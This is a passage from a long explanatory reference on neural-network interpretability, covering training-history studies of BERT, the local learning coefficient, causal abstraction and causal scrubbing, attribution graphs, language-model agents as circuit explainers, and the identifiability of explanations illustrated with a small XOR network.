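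Rewarding the model for more of the structure left its final grammar score unchanged and made everything else worse. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another strategy, which relies more on the meaning of distant words. When training penalized the structure, the loss began to drop sharply at around 6,000 steps, much earlier than usual, apparently because the model was learning this other strategy.

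When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the syntactic structure developed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. When they waited until the model had adopted the alternative, the usual jump in structure never occurred. The worst time to remove the penalty was during the change. However, the benefit of a short delay was small and no longer significant after longer training.

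### What the last checkpoint would have missed

An analyst with a single finished BERT would have found the specialised heads, removed them, seen the damage and concluded that they matter for grammar. The training experiments suggest that this appealing explanation is broadly right, so the selective neurons are better evidence for Saphra's warning than BERT is.

An analyst who relied on the comparison of 25 finished models would have dismissed the structure as irrelevant, but interfering with it during training has a large effect on grammar. Saphra suggests that changing the random seed may not vary the structure enough for its effect to show.

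The final weights also would not have shown that the structure has a drawback. An engineer who saw that removing the heads damages the model might reasonably try to encourage more of them, and would end up with a loss of 2.39 instead of 1.77. The engineer would have been wrong about how the structure affects learning, but could still have been right about what the heads do in the finished model.

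The training experiments are limited too, because they show that BERT normally needs the structure to acquire its grammar, but not that a finished BERT still uses it. A model could learn grammar with the help of these heads and later switch to another method, so that the heads are no longer used, and the numbers in the table could be exactly the same. Finding out whether the heads still matter requires intervening on the finished model and dealing with the problem of entanglement.

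### What a part does and why it is there

Philosophers of biology distinguish two senses of "function". A part's causal role is what it contributes now, and its etiological function is what it was selected for. Pumping blood is the heart's function in both senses.

The two can differ, as Saphra's example of the tawny-flanked prinia helps show. Each of these African birds lays eggs with its own pattern of swirls and speckles. European scientists assumed that the patterns were camouflage until the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help the bird tell her own eggs from those of the parasitic cuckoo finch. Later evidence supports him. For instance, host species that spread to islands without such parasites lose their elaborate egg markings over the generations.

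The first birds to reach such an island would still lay patterned eggs. The markings would no longer defend against anything, but their etiological function would be unchanged. Someone who had studied only the island could correctly report that the markings did nothing useful and still not know why the eggs had them.

Training has no population of competing birds, so "selected for" needs a translation. After *T* steps of plain gradient descent, a weight is

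*w*_T = *w*_0 − η (*g*_1 + *g*_2 + … + *g*_T),

where *w*_0 is its random starting value, η is the step size and *g*_t is the gradient at step *t*. The etiological function of a part is whatever effect on the loss pushed its weights in their final direction. BERT's specialised heads presumably grew because attention to grammatically related words lowered the loss at around step 20,000. The final weight preserves only the total, and infinitely many sequences of gradients add up to the same total. In general, then, nobody can recover the etiological function from the final weights alone. (Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, recovers part of the record.)

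A part's causal role doesn't depend on history in this way, since two networks with identical weights respond alike to every test. Saphra makes a similar distinction in the interview with Quanta Magazine, where she says that most researchers want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Finding that increasing one neuron's activity makes a model produce more French helps explain how the model works, but not why training produced that arrangement.

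Calling a part "vestigial" makes two claims. One is about its causal role: it has no use now, which an analyst can test on the finished network. The other is about its etiological function: it once had a use, which can be tested only with checkpoints or new training runs. Much of the disagreement about whether interpretation needs history comes from treating these as a single claim. An analyst needs history to establish etiological function, but for causal role, history supplies hypotheses and clues, and is useful to the extent that it makes the analysis better or faster.

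### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues, who again include Saphra, give a practical reason to learn why a mechanism developed. They criticise the habit of leaving problems until after training, which they compare to film-makers' habit of planning to "fix it in post". When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the model remained.

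They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- Predicting means using the training setup to work out what some property of the model will be, preferably before training begins and at the latest before it ends.
- Intervening means noticing that a run is going wrong and redirecting it in time.
- Designing means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

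These abilities would suggest understanding but not prove it. Biderman and colleagues point out that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough of them, without being able to explain either result.

So far, researchers have had most success with prediction, especially of the loss. They have also made some progress on memorisation. They guessed that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training, found no such effect at first, and later confirmed it with better methods. But nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise without first training the model. Design is further away. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics, and matching the training images to those statistics isn't enough.

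This programme mainly concerns future models and is less useful for judging a finished one, particularly when the developer has kept its training history private. Saphra told Quanta that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that researchers can hardly ever examine more than one training run of a large model.

### Developmental interpretability

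Researchers in developmental interpretability try to study training history systematically by looking for periods when a network's internal structure changes and working out what changed. The overall loss is often a poor guide, because it can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Many of them therefore use the local learning coefficient, a measure from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory.

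Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting good solutions. Start with a set of weights *w*\* at which the loss is at a local minimum. Now consider all the nearby weights whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε, and call the volume they fill *V*(ε). As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks according to

*V*(ε) ≈ *k* ε^λ,

where *k* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.) In words, halving the amount of extra loss that we tolerate divides the volume of acceptable weights by 2^λ. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss, so the solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify.

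For example, the left motor of the light-seeking cart without middle units has two weights, *p* and *q*. When every training lamp is straight ahead, the loss is proportional to (*p* + *q* − 1)², so the acceptable weights form a strip along the line *p* + *q* = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. With lamps on both sides, the loss is zero only at *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. The acceptable weights form a small ellipse around that point, with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. The coefficient is higher because training now constrains both weights instead of just their sum.

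Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient. They take small, noisy steps around *w*\*, with a pull that keeps the steps close to it, and record the average rise in loss, which is small when the coefficient is low.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, made such estimates throughout the training of a small language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, which divided training into five stages. They then looked for changes in each stage. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

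| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens, and learned common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads in the second layer completed an induction circuit |
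| After 17,000 | No significant change |

An induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so if the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, it predicts "B". A head in the first layer attaches to each token a record of the one before it. When "A" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the token whose record contains "A", which is "B", and copies it. Hoogland and colleagues found that the relevant heads started to work through shared channels during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. The final weights contain the finished circuit but don't show this earlier step.

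The stages were similar with other random seeds, but Hoogland and colleagues did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure, and they don't claim that other transformers go through the same stages. The coefficient is also defined only at a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training has usually not reached. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by measuring changes in the network's outputs instead of changes in its loss.

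The coefficient also fell during the third stage, and existing theories of training don't explain why. Hoogland and colleagues saw similar falls in a second, smaller network, which they trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Many of that network's weights shrank to zero, and it got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones.

Researchers can use a change in the coefficient to decide when in training to look, but they still have to analyse the checkpoints to find out what happened. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence so far is largely retrospective. Researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training ended, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. The method therefore doesn't yet provide the first of the three abilities that Biderman and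 colleagues want.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by interfering with a circuit's formation, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind on induction circuits. These circuits normally need two layers, so the experimenters built the first layer's contribution into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner. This supports the claim that the circuit produces the ability, which its timing alone could not establish.

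### Newer work on the order of learning

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the coefficient to one attention head at a time. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, heads of the same type had similar curves over training. The researchers also used the method to discover an undocumented circuit that recognises common groups of tokens, even when other tokens come between them. This is probably the best example here of training history helping researchers find a mechanism in the trained network, because they didn't need to decide beforehand what kind of head to look for. However, heads of the same type also had similar coefficients at the end of training, so some of this information was available without the checkpoints. The researchers have demonstrated the method only on very small models.

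If networks always learned in the same order, an investigator could guess what a part does from when it formed in training. Models trained on real text seem to begin with simple local patterns. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which the models' predictions first resemble the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports a similar order in a model trained on artificial data. Early in training, the model used only pairs and triples, and only its first layers were active. Later, its middle layers came to represent the deeper structure of the sequences.

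But transformers can also learn abstract or coarse structure first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows a transformer through 150 saved states as it learns an artificial grammar. The model distinguished the most abstract categories first and had not learned all the local ones until step 134,000. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) also finds that a transformer with about 2 million weights learned coarse structure before fine detail, although its experiments did not identify the circuits responsible.

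These results may not conflict. Deep linear networks learn the strongest relationships in their data first, and the strongest relationship could be local in ordinary English and global in an invented grammar. If so, knowing when a part formed during training is useful evidence only to someone who also knows a lot about the training data.

### The same algorithm in different components

An explanation of one checkpoint may not hold for the next. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues compared circuits at different points in training and in models of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the particular neurons that carried them out varied considerably.

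Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description. It may be true of one checkpoint, but a scientific theory should describe what stays the same. They add that in some settings the high-level mechanism also varies widely from one training run to another.

This finding partly helps analysts of finished networks, because an algorithm they have correctly identified has a fair chance of applying to neighbouring checkpoints, even if their list of components doesn't. But they would need several checkpoints to confirm this and to tell which parts of an explanation are stable.

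Components can exchange roles during training, which also complicates the idea that a part's history explains its job. The attention head that performs a step at the end of training may not be the one that first learned it, so that head's history may not show how the network learned the algorithm.

Sometimes a component remains but its function changes. According to Barez and colleagues, some induction heads at first continue repeated sequences and later become heads that help the model carry out a task from a few examples. An investigator who watched one of these heads form and then stopped looking would describe it by its old function. They would need to test the final checkpoint to discover the new one.

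## The view that a finished network can be understood by testing guesses

When a component's function changes during training, only its latest function affects what the finished network does. Analysts who study finished networks use this point to argue that, in general, nobody needs a network's history to explain how it works now. They think investigators can find the mechanism by making guesses and testing them on the network itself.

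### What the weights determine

Write *x* for the input, *w* for the weights and *f* for the series of arithmetic steps that the architecture lays down. Then

output = *f*(*x*, *w*).

For a chatbot, *x* includes the whole conversation so far and any random numbers that the program uses to choose among likely words. Training history does not appear in the equation, and an intervention only replaces one of the steps in *f*, so networks with identical weights respond alike to every test, whatever their pasts. A complete account of how the network operates now therefore never has to mention how training went. (If a system keeps updating its weights while people use it, the argument applies to each moment separately.)

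A network's weights are a complete account of it in one sense, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) observes that they don't help people understand the principles behind what the network does. Analysts want a simple algorithm that people can follow and that is faithful to the network's arithmetic.

The argument does not show that anyone can find such an algorithm by studying the weights. The number 2,021 completely determines its prime factors, 43 and 47, and the same is true of a number several hundred digits long. But it may be too hard for anyone to work out the long number's factors, even though the person who multiplied them together can say what they are. Knowing how a network was trained is less helpful than asking that person, because gradient descent leaves no record of what each part is for. Checkpoints might still make the search easier, and the argument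 does not rule that out. It also does not show that a simple algorithm exists.

The search can be large. A layer of 1,000 units contains about 10³⁰¹ different groups of units that might together hold some intermediate result. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford AI Lab post by researchers who helped develop the tests described below, calls the number of possible matches between an algorithm and a network astronomical. It warns that an analyst who tests the wrong matches may miss a real structure.

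### Decompose, describe, validate

The three steps of reverse engineering are to decompose the network, describe its parts and validate the descriptions. Analysts usually repeat these steps.

Single neurons are often poor parts to start with. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, because a network has more features to represent than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses the original's activity as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Depending on the settings they choose, researchers find either a few broad features or many narrow ones.

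Many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is a single true set. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on their purpose, without asking which is the correct way to divide an animal. This is a good reply when one set of features is just a finer version of the other, since both can be accurate. It doesn't help when two sets lead to different predictions about the same intervention.

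Analysts describe a part of a network by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it affects. They may also use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activity. Probes can mislead. Williams and colleagues recount how researchers trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true, and took the results as evidence of what the model believed. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, objected that the probes did not work reliably on new kinds of statement, and that information only counts as a belief if the model uses it. Later researchers built better datasets and altered the activity to see whether the model's outputs changed accordingly.

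That last experiment belongs to the third step, in which the analyst predicts what a change will do if the description is right, makes the change and compares the result with the prediction.

Investigators can start with either a guess about the algorithm or a circuit. Those who start with a circuit find the components that matter for a task, often with software that removes connections one by one, and then ask what each component does. For example, in 2023 researchers identified 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This approach needs no prior idea of the algorithm, but it can leave the analyst with a list of parts and no explanation. The list may also include connections the circuit doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests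 to published circuits and found that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Others begin with an algorithm. For many tasks it is easy to write down a few simple procedures, and researchers then test whether the network follows one of them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) searched a language model called Alpaca for internal activity that matched each variable in a proposed algorithm. An analyst who starts with an algorithm knows exactly what to test, but will learn much less if the network does something nobody thought of.

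### Swapping activity in a network that adds

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what it takes for a network to follow an algorithm. The analyst matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the matching part.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*. The network always gets the right total, so an analyst can't tell from its answers how it computes them. It might add *a* and *b* first, or *b* and *c*. Suppose she suspects that one unit in the middle layer holds *a* + *b*. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 1, 2). Then she runs the base input again, but replaces the unit's activity with its activity from the source run.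 This is called an interchange intervention. If the rest of the network runs as before, the output is evidence of what the unit holds.

| What the unit holds | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* | (4 + 1) + 3 | 8 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + (1 + 2) | 4 |
| *a* + *c* | (4 + 2) + 2 | 8 |

An output of 4 would refute the analyst's guess. An output of 8 would support it but would also fit *a* + *c*, so she needs more swaps. If the source were (4, 1, 9), *a* + *b* would again give 8, while *a* + *c* would give 15.

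After many swaps, she can calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps in which the algorithm and the network give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tried).

If the accuracy is 100% over all possible swaps, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. If it is lower, the abstraction is approximate, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Recent work such as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy to measure how faithful an explanation is. This measure is stricter than ordinary testing, because a network can answer every question correctly and still score badly on the swaps.

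The figure means little unless we know which inputs the analyst used. Suppose the unit holds *b* + *c* but she has guessed *a* + *b*. With a base of (*a*, *b*, *c*) and a source of (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′), her guess predicts *a*′ + *b*′ + *c*, but the network gives *a* + *b*′ + *c*′. These are equal only when *a*′ − *a* = *c*′ − *c*. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, that happens in 6.7% of swaps, so her mistake would be obvious. If the numbers are all randomly 0 or 1, it happens in 37.5%. If she uses only inputs in which *a* and *c* are equal, her wrong guess will score 100%.

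Real networks seldom keep a variable in one unit, so analysts also swap combinations of units. In cart B, the middle units carry the sum and the difference of the two sensor readings. Half their total always equals the left reading, though neither unit holds it alone. If the left reading is 3 and the right is 1, the middle units are 4 and 2. To swap in a left reading of 5 from another run, the analyst sets them to 6 and 4. The right motor, which depends on the left sensor, then runs at 5, and the left motor stays at 1. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction to cover swaps like this, in which the analyst in effect rotates the network's activity before intervening. Because the extended theory allows more kinds of swap, an explanation in terms of the separate readings now fits both carts, and more than one explanation can pass the same test.

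### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the analyst predicts how the output will change. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test in which the analyst instead makes every replacement that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the explanation is right, then checks whether performance falls.

If the unit in the adding network holds *a* + *b*, as guessed, its activity should be the same for (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 7), since *a* + *b* is 3 in both. Swapping in the activity from the second input should therefore leave the first input's answer at 6. If the unit really holds *b* + *c*, the answer becomes 1 + 7, or 8. Any part that the explanation treats as irrelevant gets its activity from a random input. The procedure works back through the network from the output, making all the permitted replacements at once, and repeats this for many inputs. A more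 specific explanation of the network's insides permits more replacements, so it is more likely to fail the test than one that gives very little detail.

Redwood Research replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input instead of setting it to zero, which partly addresses Saphra's warning about entangled components. In the earlier example, setting to zero an old unit that always adds 5 makes it look essential, because a newer unit still subtracts 5. But the old unit's activity on any other input is also 5, so the replacement changes nothing, and the analyst can correctly conclude, without knowing the training history, that the unit carries no information the network needs. If the old unit's output varied with the input and the newer unit tracked it, however, replacing the activity of only one would upset the balance, and that unit would wrongly look essential.

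Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its explanation claimed that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. It also included claims about where these heads get their information. Redwood scored the results on a scale from 0%, the network's loss when the correct answers are shuffled, to 100%, its normal loss. The explanation recovered 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which of the more detailed claims the researchers included. The final version, which included all of them and combined activity from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, recovered 72%. The explanation was therefore mostly right about what the network checks but less accurate about how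 it does so.

### Testing the induction circuit

Redwood's researchers then studied the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, in a small language model with two layers of attention heads. People had already described the circuit, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the model's performance the usual description explained.

An attention head uses a query from the current token, and keys and values from earlier tokens. The query represents roughly what to look for. Comparing it with the keys determines which tokens the head attends to, and the head copies those tokens' values. In the simple account of induction, each key is a first-layer head's record of the preceding token, while the query and value come directly from the tokens themselves.

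Redwood tested this account on ordinary web text, choosing passages that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The researchers scored the model on the word that came next, whether or not induction would have predicted it, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction. The simple account recovered only 35% of the model's performance.

They then looked for what was missing and made three changes:

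- The second-layer head could compare three consecutive tokens, instead of just one, when deciding whether it had found a match.
- The query and the value could also depend on what the first layer had computed at the current position.
- Three first-layer heads that look for earlier copies of the current token received special treatment. The new account assumed that all that mattered was what they would have produced by looking only at the current token.

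The revised account recovered 86%. The researchers got there by testing guesses, without any training history. They could tell from a poor score that something was missing, and they could look for it with each revision. The simple account is convincing, and most descriptions of induction give it, including the one earlier in this reference, but it left about two-thirds of the performance unexplained in a model with only two layers.

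Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, was much more pessimistic. He later wrote that causal scrubbing was useful mainly for its negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and that nobody will. He also thinks few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with reasonable success on small networks, including one trained on clock arithmetic, but agreed that it often gives disappointing scores.

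The scores are hard to interpret. After a few months, a member of the team admitted to being confused about what they meant. A false explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb that works only in some situations, and has a second circuit that restrains the rule elsewhere. If the analyst tests only the situations where the rule works, the second circuit only makes the model perform worse, so an explanation that omits it can appear better than it is. A score of 86% therefore doesn't mean the researchers have correctly described 86% of the mechanism.

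### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic has studied much larger models with a method that begins with their parts. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, explains how the company's attribution graphs work. The blocks of neurons between a transformer's attention heads are particularly hard to read, so researchers train a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder, which produces nearly the same results using features that are easier to interpret. They run a prompt through this replacement model and trace which features influence which others, up to the next word. The resulting graph shows the intermediate steps for that one prompt. Because the replacement is only an approximation, the graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers developed tools to validate it.

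They introduced the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model and then used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison singles out the finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three different languages. An analyst who saw only the answers could not tell whether the model had one procedure for all three languages or three separate ones that gave matching answers.

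The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said the examples they presented were successes. The estimate is their own judgement, and "insight" is a lower standard than a complete mechanism. The figure also can't be compared directly with Redwood's 86%, which is a share of performance on one behaviour of a tiny model. Still, a quarter is a substantial result for a commercial language model, particularly because the researchers didn't have to know in advance which steps they would find.

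One known reason for the failures is that the original method takes attention patterns as given. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to that word, which for many prompts is the main thing an analyst wants to know. Anthropic's researchers later extended the method to trace the features that cause a head to attend to a particular word.

### Where guesses come from

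An analyst can't test an explanation that nobody has thought of. This is a serious objection to starting from a candidate algorithm, especially when a model does something surprising. For example, a network trained on clock arithmetic turned out to represent numbers as waves, which few people would have suggested as a way to add.

Knowledge of the task is one source of ideas to test. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr developed for studying the brain. It separates what a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It could represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. If it uses decimal, it could add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column exceeds nine. Silicon chips or mechanical wheels could perform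 those steps. Each level limits the others, so we can rule out most algorithms if we know that the machine does addition, and more if we know what its parts can do.

He and colleagues think that interpretability researchers neglect the first of these levels. They cite the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram has not been enough to explain its behaviour. For neural networks, they advise working out what problem a model is solving before looking for the parts that solve it. Work like that of McCoy and colleagues, who predicted language models' errors on ciphers from the fact that the models were trained to predict the next word, could help even an analyst who has no interest in the details of training. A rough idea of how a network was trained can suggest what to look for in its weights.

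A model's mistakes can also suggest guesses about how it works. Williams and colleagues argue that careful studies of where a model fails can reveal signs of the algorithm it uses. A model that adds column by column should have the most trouble when it has to carry across many columns in a row, while one that has memorised common sums should have the most trouble with unusual numbers. Either pattern would help an analyst choose which guess to test first, though it would not prove the mechanism.

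The objection also loses some force because analysts don't need to guess a whole algorithm at once. They can test the claim that one unit holds *a* + *b* without understanding the rest of the network. The induction study shows that even a first guess that is very wrong can be useful if a test shows how wrong it is. Analysts can also use methods such as attribution graphs to find candidate steps that nobody had thought of. The objection remains strong where every test fails. An analyst who has tried 50 algorithms without success can't tell whether the network uses one they haven't tried or nothing that a person would recognise as an algorithm.

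### Language models as investigators

Testing guesses takes a lot of skilled labour, and language models might be able to do some of it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines one component of a circuit at a time. A language model writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes what it does, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the model tries again, up to three times.

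Khan and colleagues tested the system on 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles they knew. For each component, the system had to choose among five types, such as parts that collect information from several positions and parts that transform a value, and describe the component's job in words. It also had to describe what the whole circuit did. The researchers left out the famous GPT-2 circuit because the system might just reproduce the published answer.

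Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at identifying component types, with 79% right. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at identifying the overall task, at 83%. The models were much worse at describing individual components, where the highest average score was 0.59 out of 1. The strongest models nearly always based their first proposals on what they had observed, and most problems arose later. Some of their tests checked only part of a claim, and GPT-5.4, which designed the best tests, wrote code that ran without errors only 52% of the time.

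Skipping the tests reduced accuracy on the overall task by between 1 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model, so the models could often guess the right answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues found the same thing when they gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, with no instructions on how to proceed. It identified the task as often as their system did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it worked out the answer from examples of inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct answer worked out from inputs and outputs alone is not evidence of the mechanism, just as watching a cart doesn't reveal its wiring.

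Guessing was less reliable on a naturally trained network. Khan and colleagues gave the system ten components of Llama-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Other researchers had identified these components as relevant when the model adds three numbers. Some looked important because their activity indicated the right answer, but intervening on them made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done well on the small networks, got seven wrong, often because it treated activity that accompanied the answer as a cause of it.

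These results suggest that a shortage of ideas may matter less than the objection about guesses implies, at least when somebody has already found the right components, as Khan and colleagues had. Plausible explanations are becoming easier to produce, so tests that can reject them are becoming more important.

### Mechanisms and complex systems

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. They see large networks as complex systems, in which many weak connections join huge numbers of components, and say that scientists don't explain such systems by taking them apart. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't count each neuron's contribution to a decision. They also suggest that if a paragraph could capture what a leading model's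 terabytes of weights do, engineers could have built a far smaller model.

They also cite explanations and methods that did poorly when tested. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but it responded to quite different sentences when researchers switched datasets. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, and the explanation became less accurate when they slightly changed the format of the question. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

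Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanism doesn't have to consist of the smallest parts. The heart is a mechanism for pumping blood, and describing its chambers and valves is no less mechanistic than describing its molecules. Causal abstraction is similarly flexible, since a variable in the algorithm can correspond to a pattern across thousands of neurons. Analysts therefore don't have to work at the lowest level. This also makes the two sides closer than they may appear. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour. This method also studies and intervenes on a finished network, and it requires no more knowledge of the training history than finding a circuit does.

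Geiger and colleagues accept the comparison with the weather and the economy, but stress that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, whereas nobody can set the position of every molecule in a storm and run it again. Researchers can therefore test claims about a network's structure much more rigorously. The failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list partly support this, because experiments on trained networks exposed the problems with the saliency maps and the BERT neuron without using checkpoints. But exact measurements don't make the right explanation any simpler, and the same list shows how easily researchers accept a wrong one before anyone tests it.

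The argument from size resembles Lillicrap and Kording's and has the same weakness. An analyst who wants to know how a model adds three numbers doesn't have to summarise everything else in its weights. Rare cases are a harder problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a large model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that a failure in those situations would often be dangerous. If an explanation predicts the result of 95% of swaps, the analyst knows that something is missing and can study the other 5% to find it. But the percentage covers only the inputs that somebody chose to test. An explanation could match the network on all of them and still be wrong about an unusual input for which the network uses a different mechanism.

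## Whether the tests can single out one mechanism

Even if an explanation matched a network on every possible input, other explanations might pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of the kind sought that fits the available evidence.

Whether the tests can single out one mechanism depends on the evidence and on the kinds of explanation we consider. Suppose all we know about two whole numbers is that they add up to 10. They could be 7 and 3, or 6 and 4, among other pairs. If we also learn that they differ by 4, they must be 7 and 3. If we had a good reason to consider only pairs of equal numbers, the total alone would be enough to identify them.

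An analyst who guesses at a mechanism and tests the guess will usually stop at the first explanation that passes. If other explanations would also have passed, her result partly reflects which one she happened to try first. The method therefore depends on identifiability, meaning that the tests can rule out all but one explanation. Braitenberg thought that behaviour alone could never reveal a hidden mechanism. Several explanations can also fit a neural network's internal workings, though analysts had hoped to avoid the ambiguity by examining them.

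### Two explanations of one small network

A very small network is enough to show this. Its task is "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is on. On counts as 1 and off as 0. The network has four middle units, each of which replaces negative results with zero:

- *u*₁ = *A* + *B*
- *u*₂ = *A* + *B* − 1
- *u*₃ = *A* − *B*
- *u*₄ = *B* − *A*

The output unit calculates *u*₁ − 2*u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₄ and answers yes if the total is more than ½.

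| *A*, *B* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | *u*₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

One analyst switches off *u*₃ and *u*₄. The totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every answer is still right. She concludes that the network checks that at least one input is on and that the two inputs are not both on. A second analyst switches off *u*₁ and *u*₂. His totals are also 0, 1, 1 and 0, and he concludes that the network detects *A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*. These are different algorithms in different units, and each correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention within its own circuit.

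The circuit an analyst finds can depend on the order in which the search happens to test the units. Suppose a program goes through the units one at a time and removes each one if the rest still give the right answers. It ends up with *u*₃ and *u*₄ if it starts with *u*₁, but with *u*₁ and *u*₂ if it starts with *u*₄.

Of the 16 ways to keep or remove the four units, six leave a network that gets everything right. If we add an exact copy of each unit, 148 of the 256 possible selections do.

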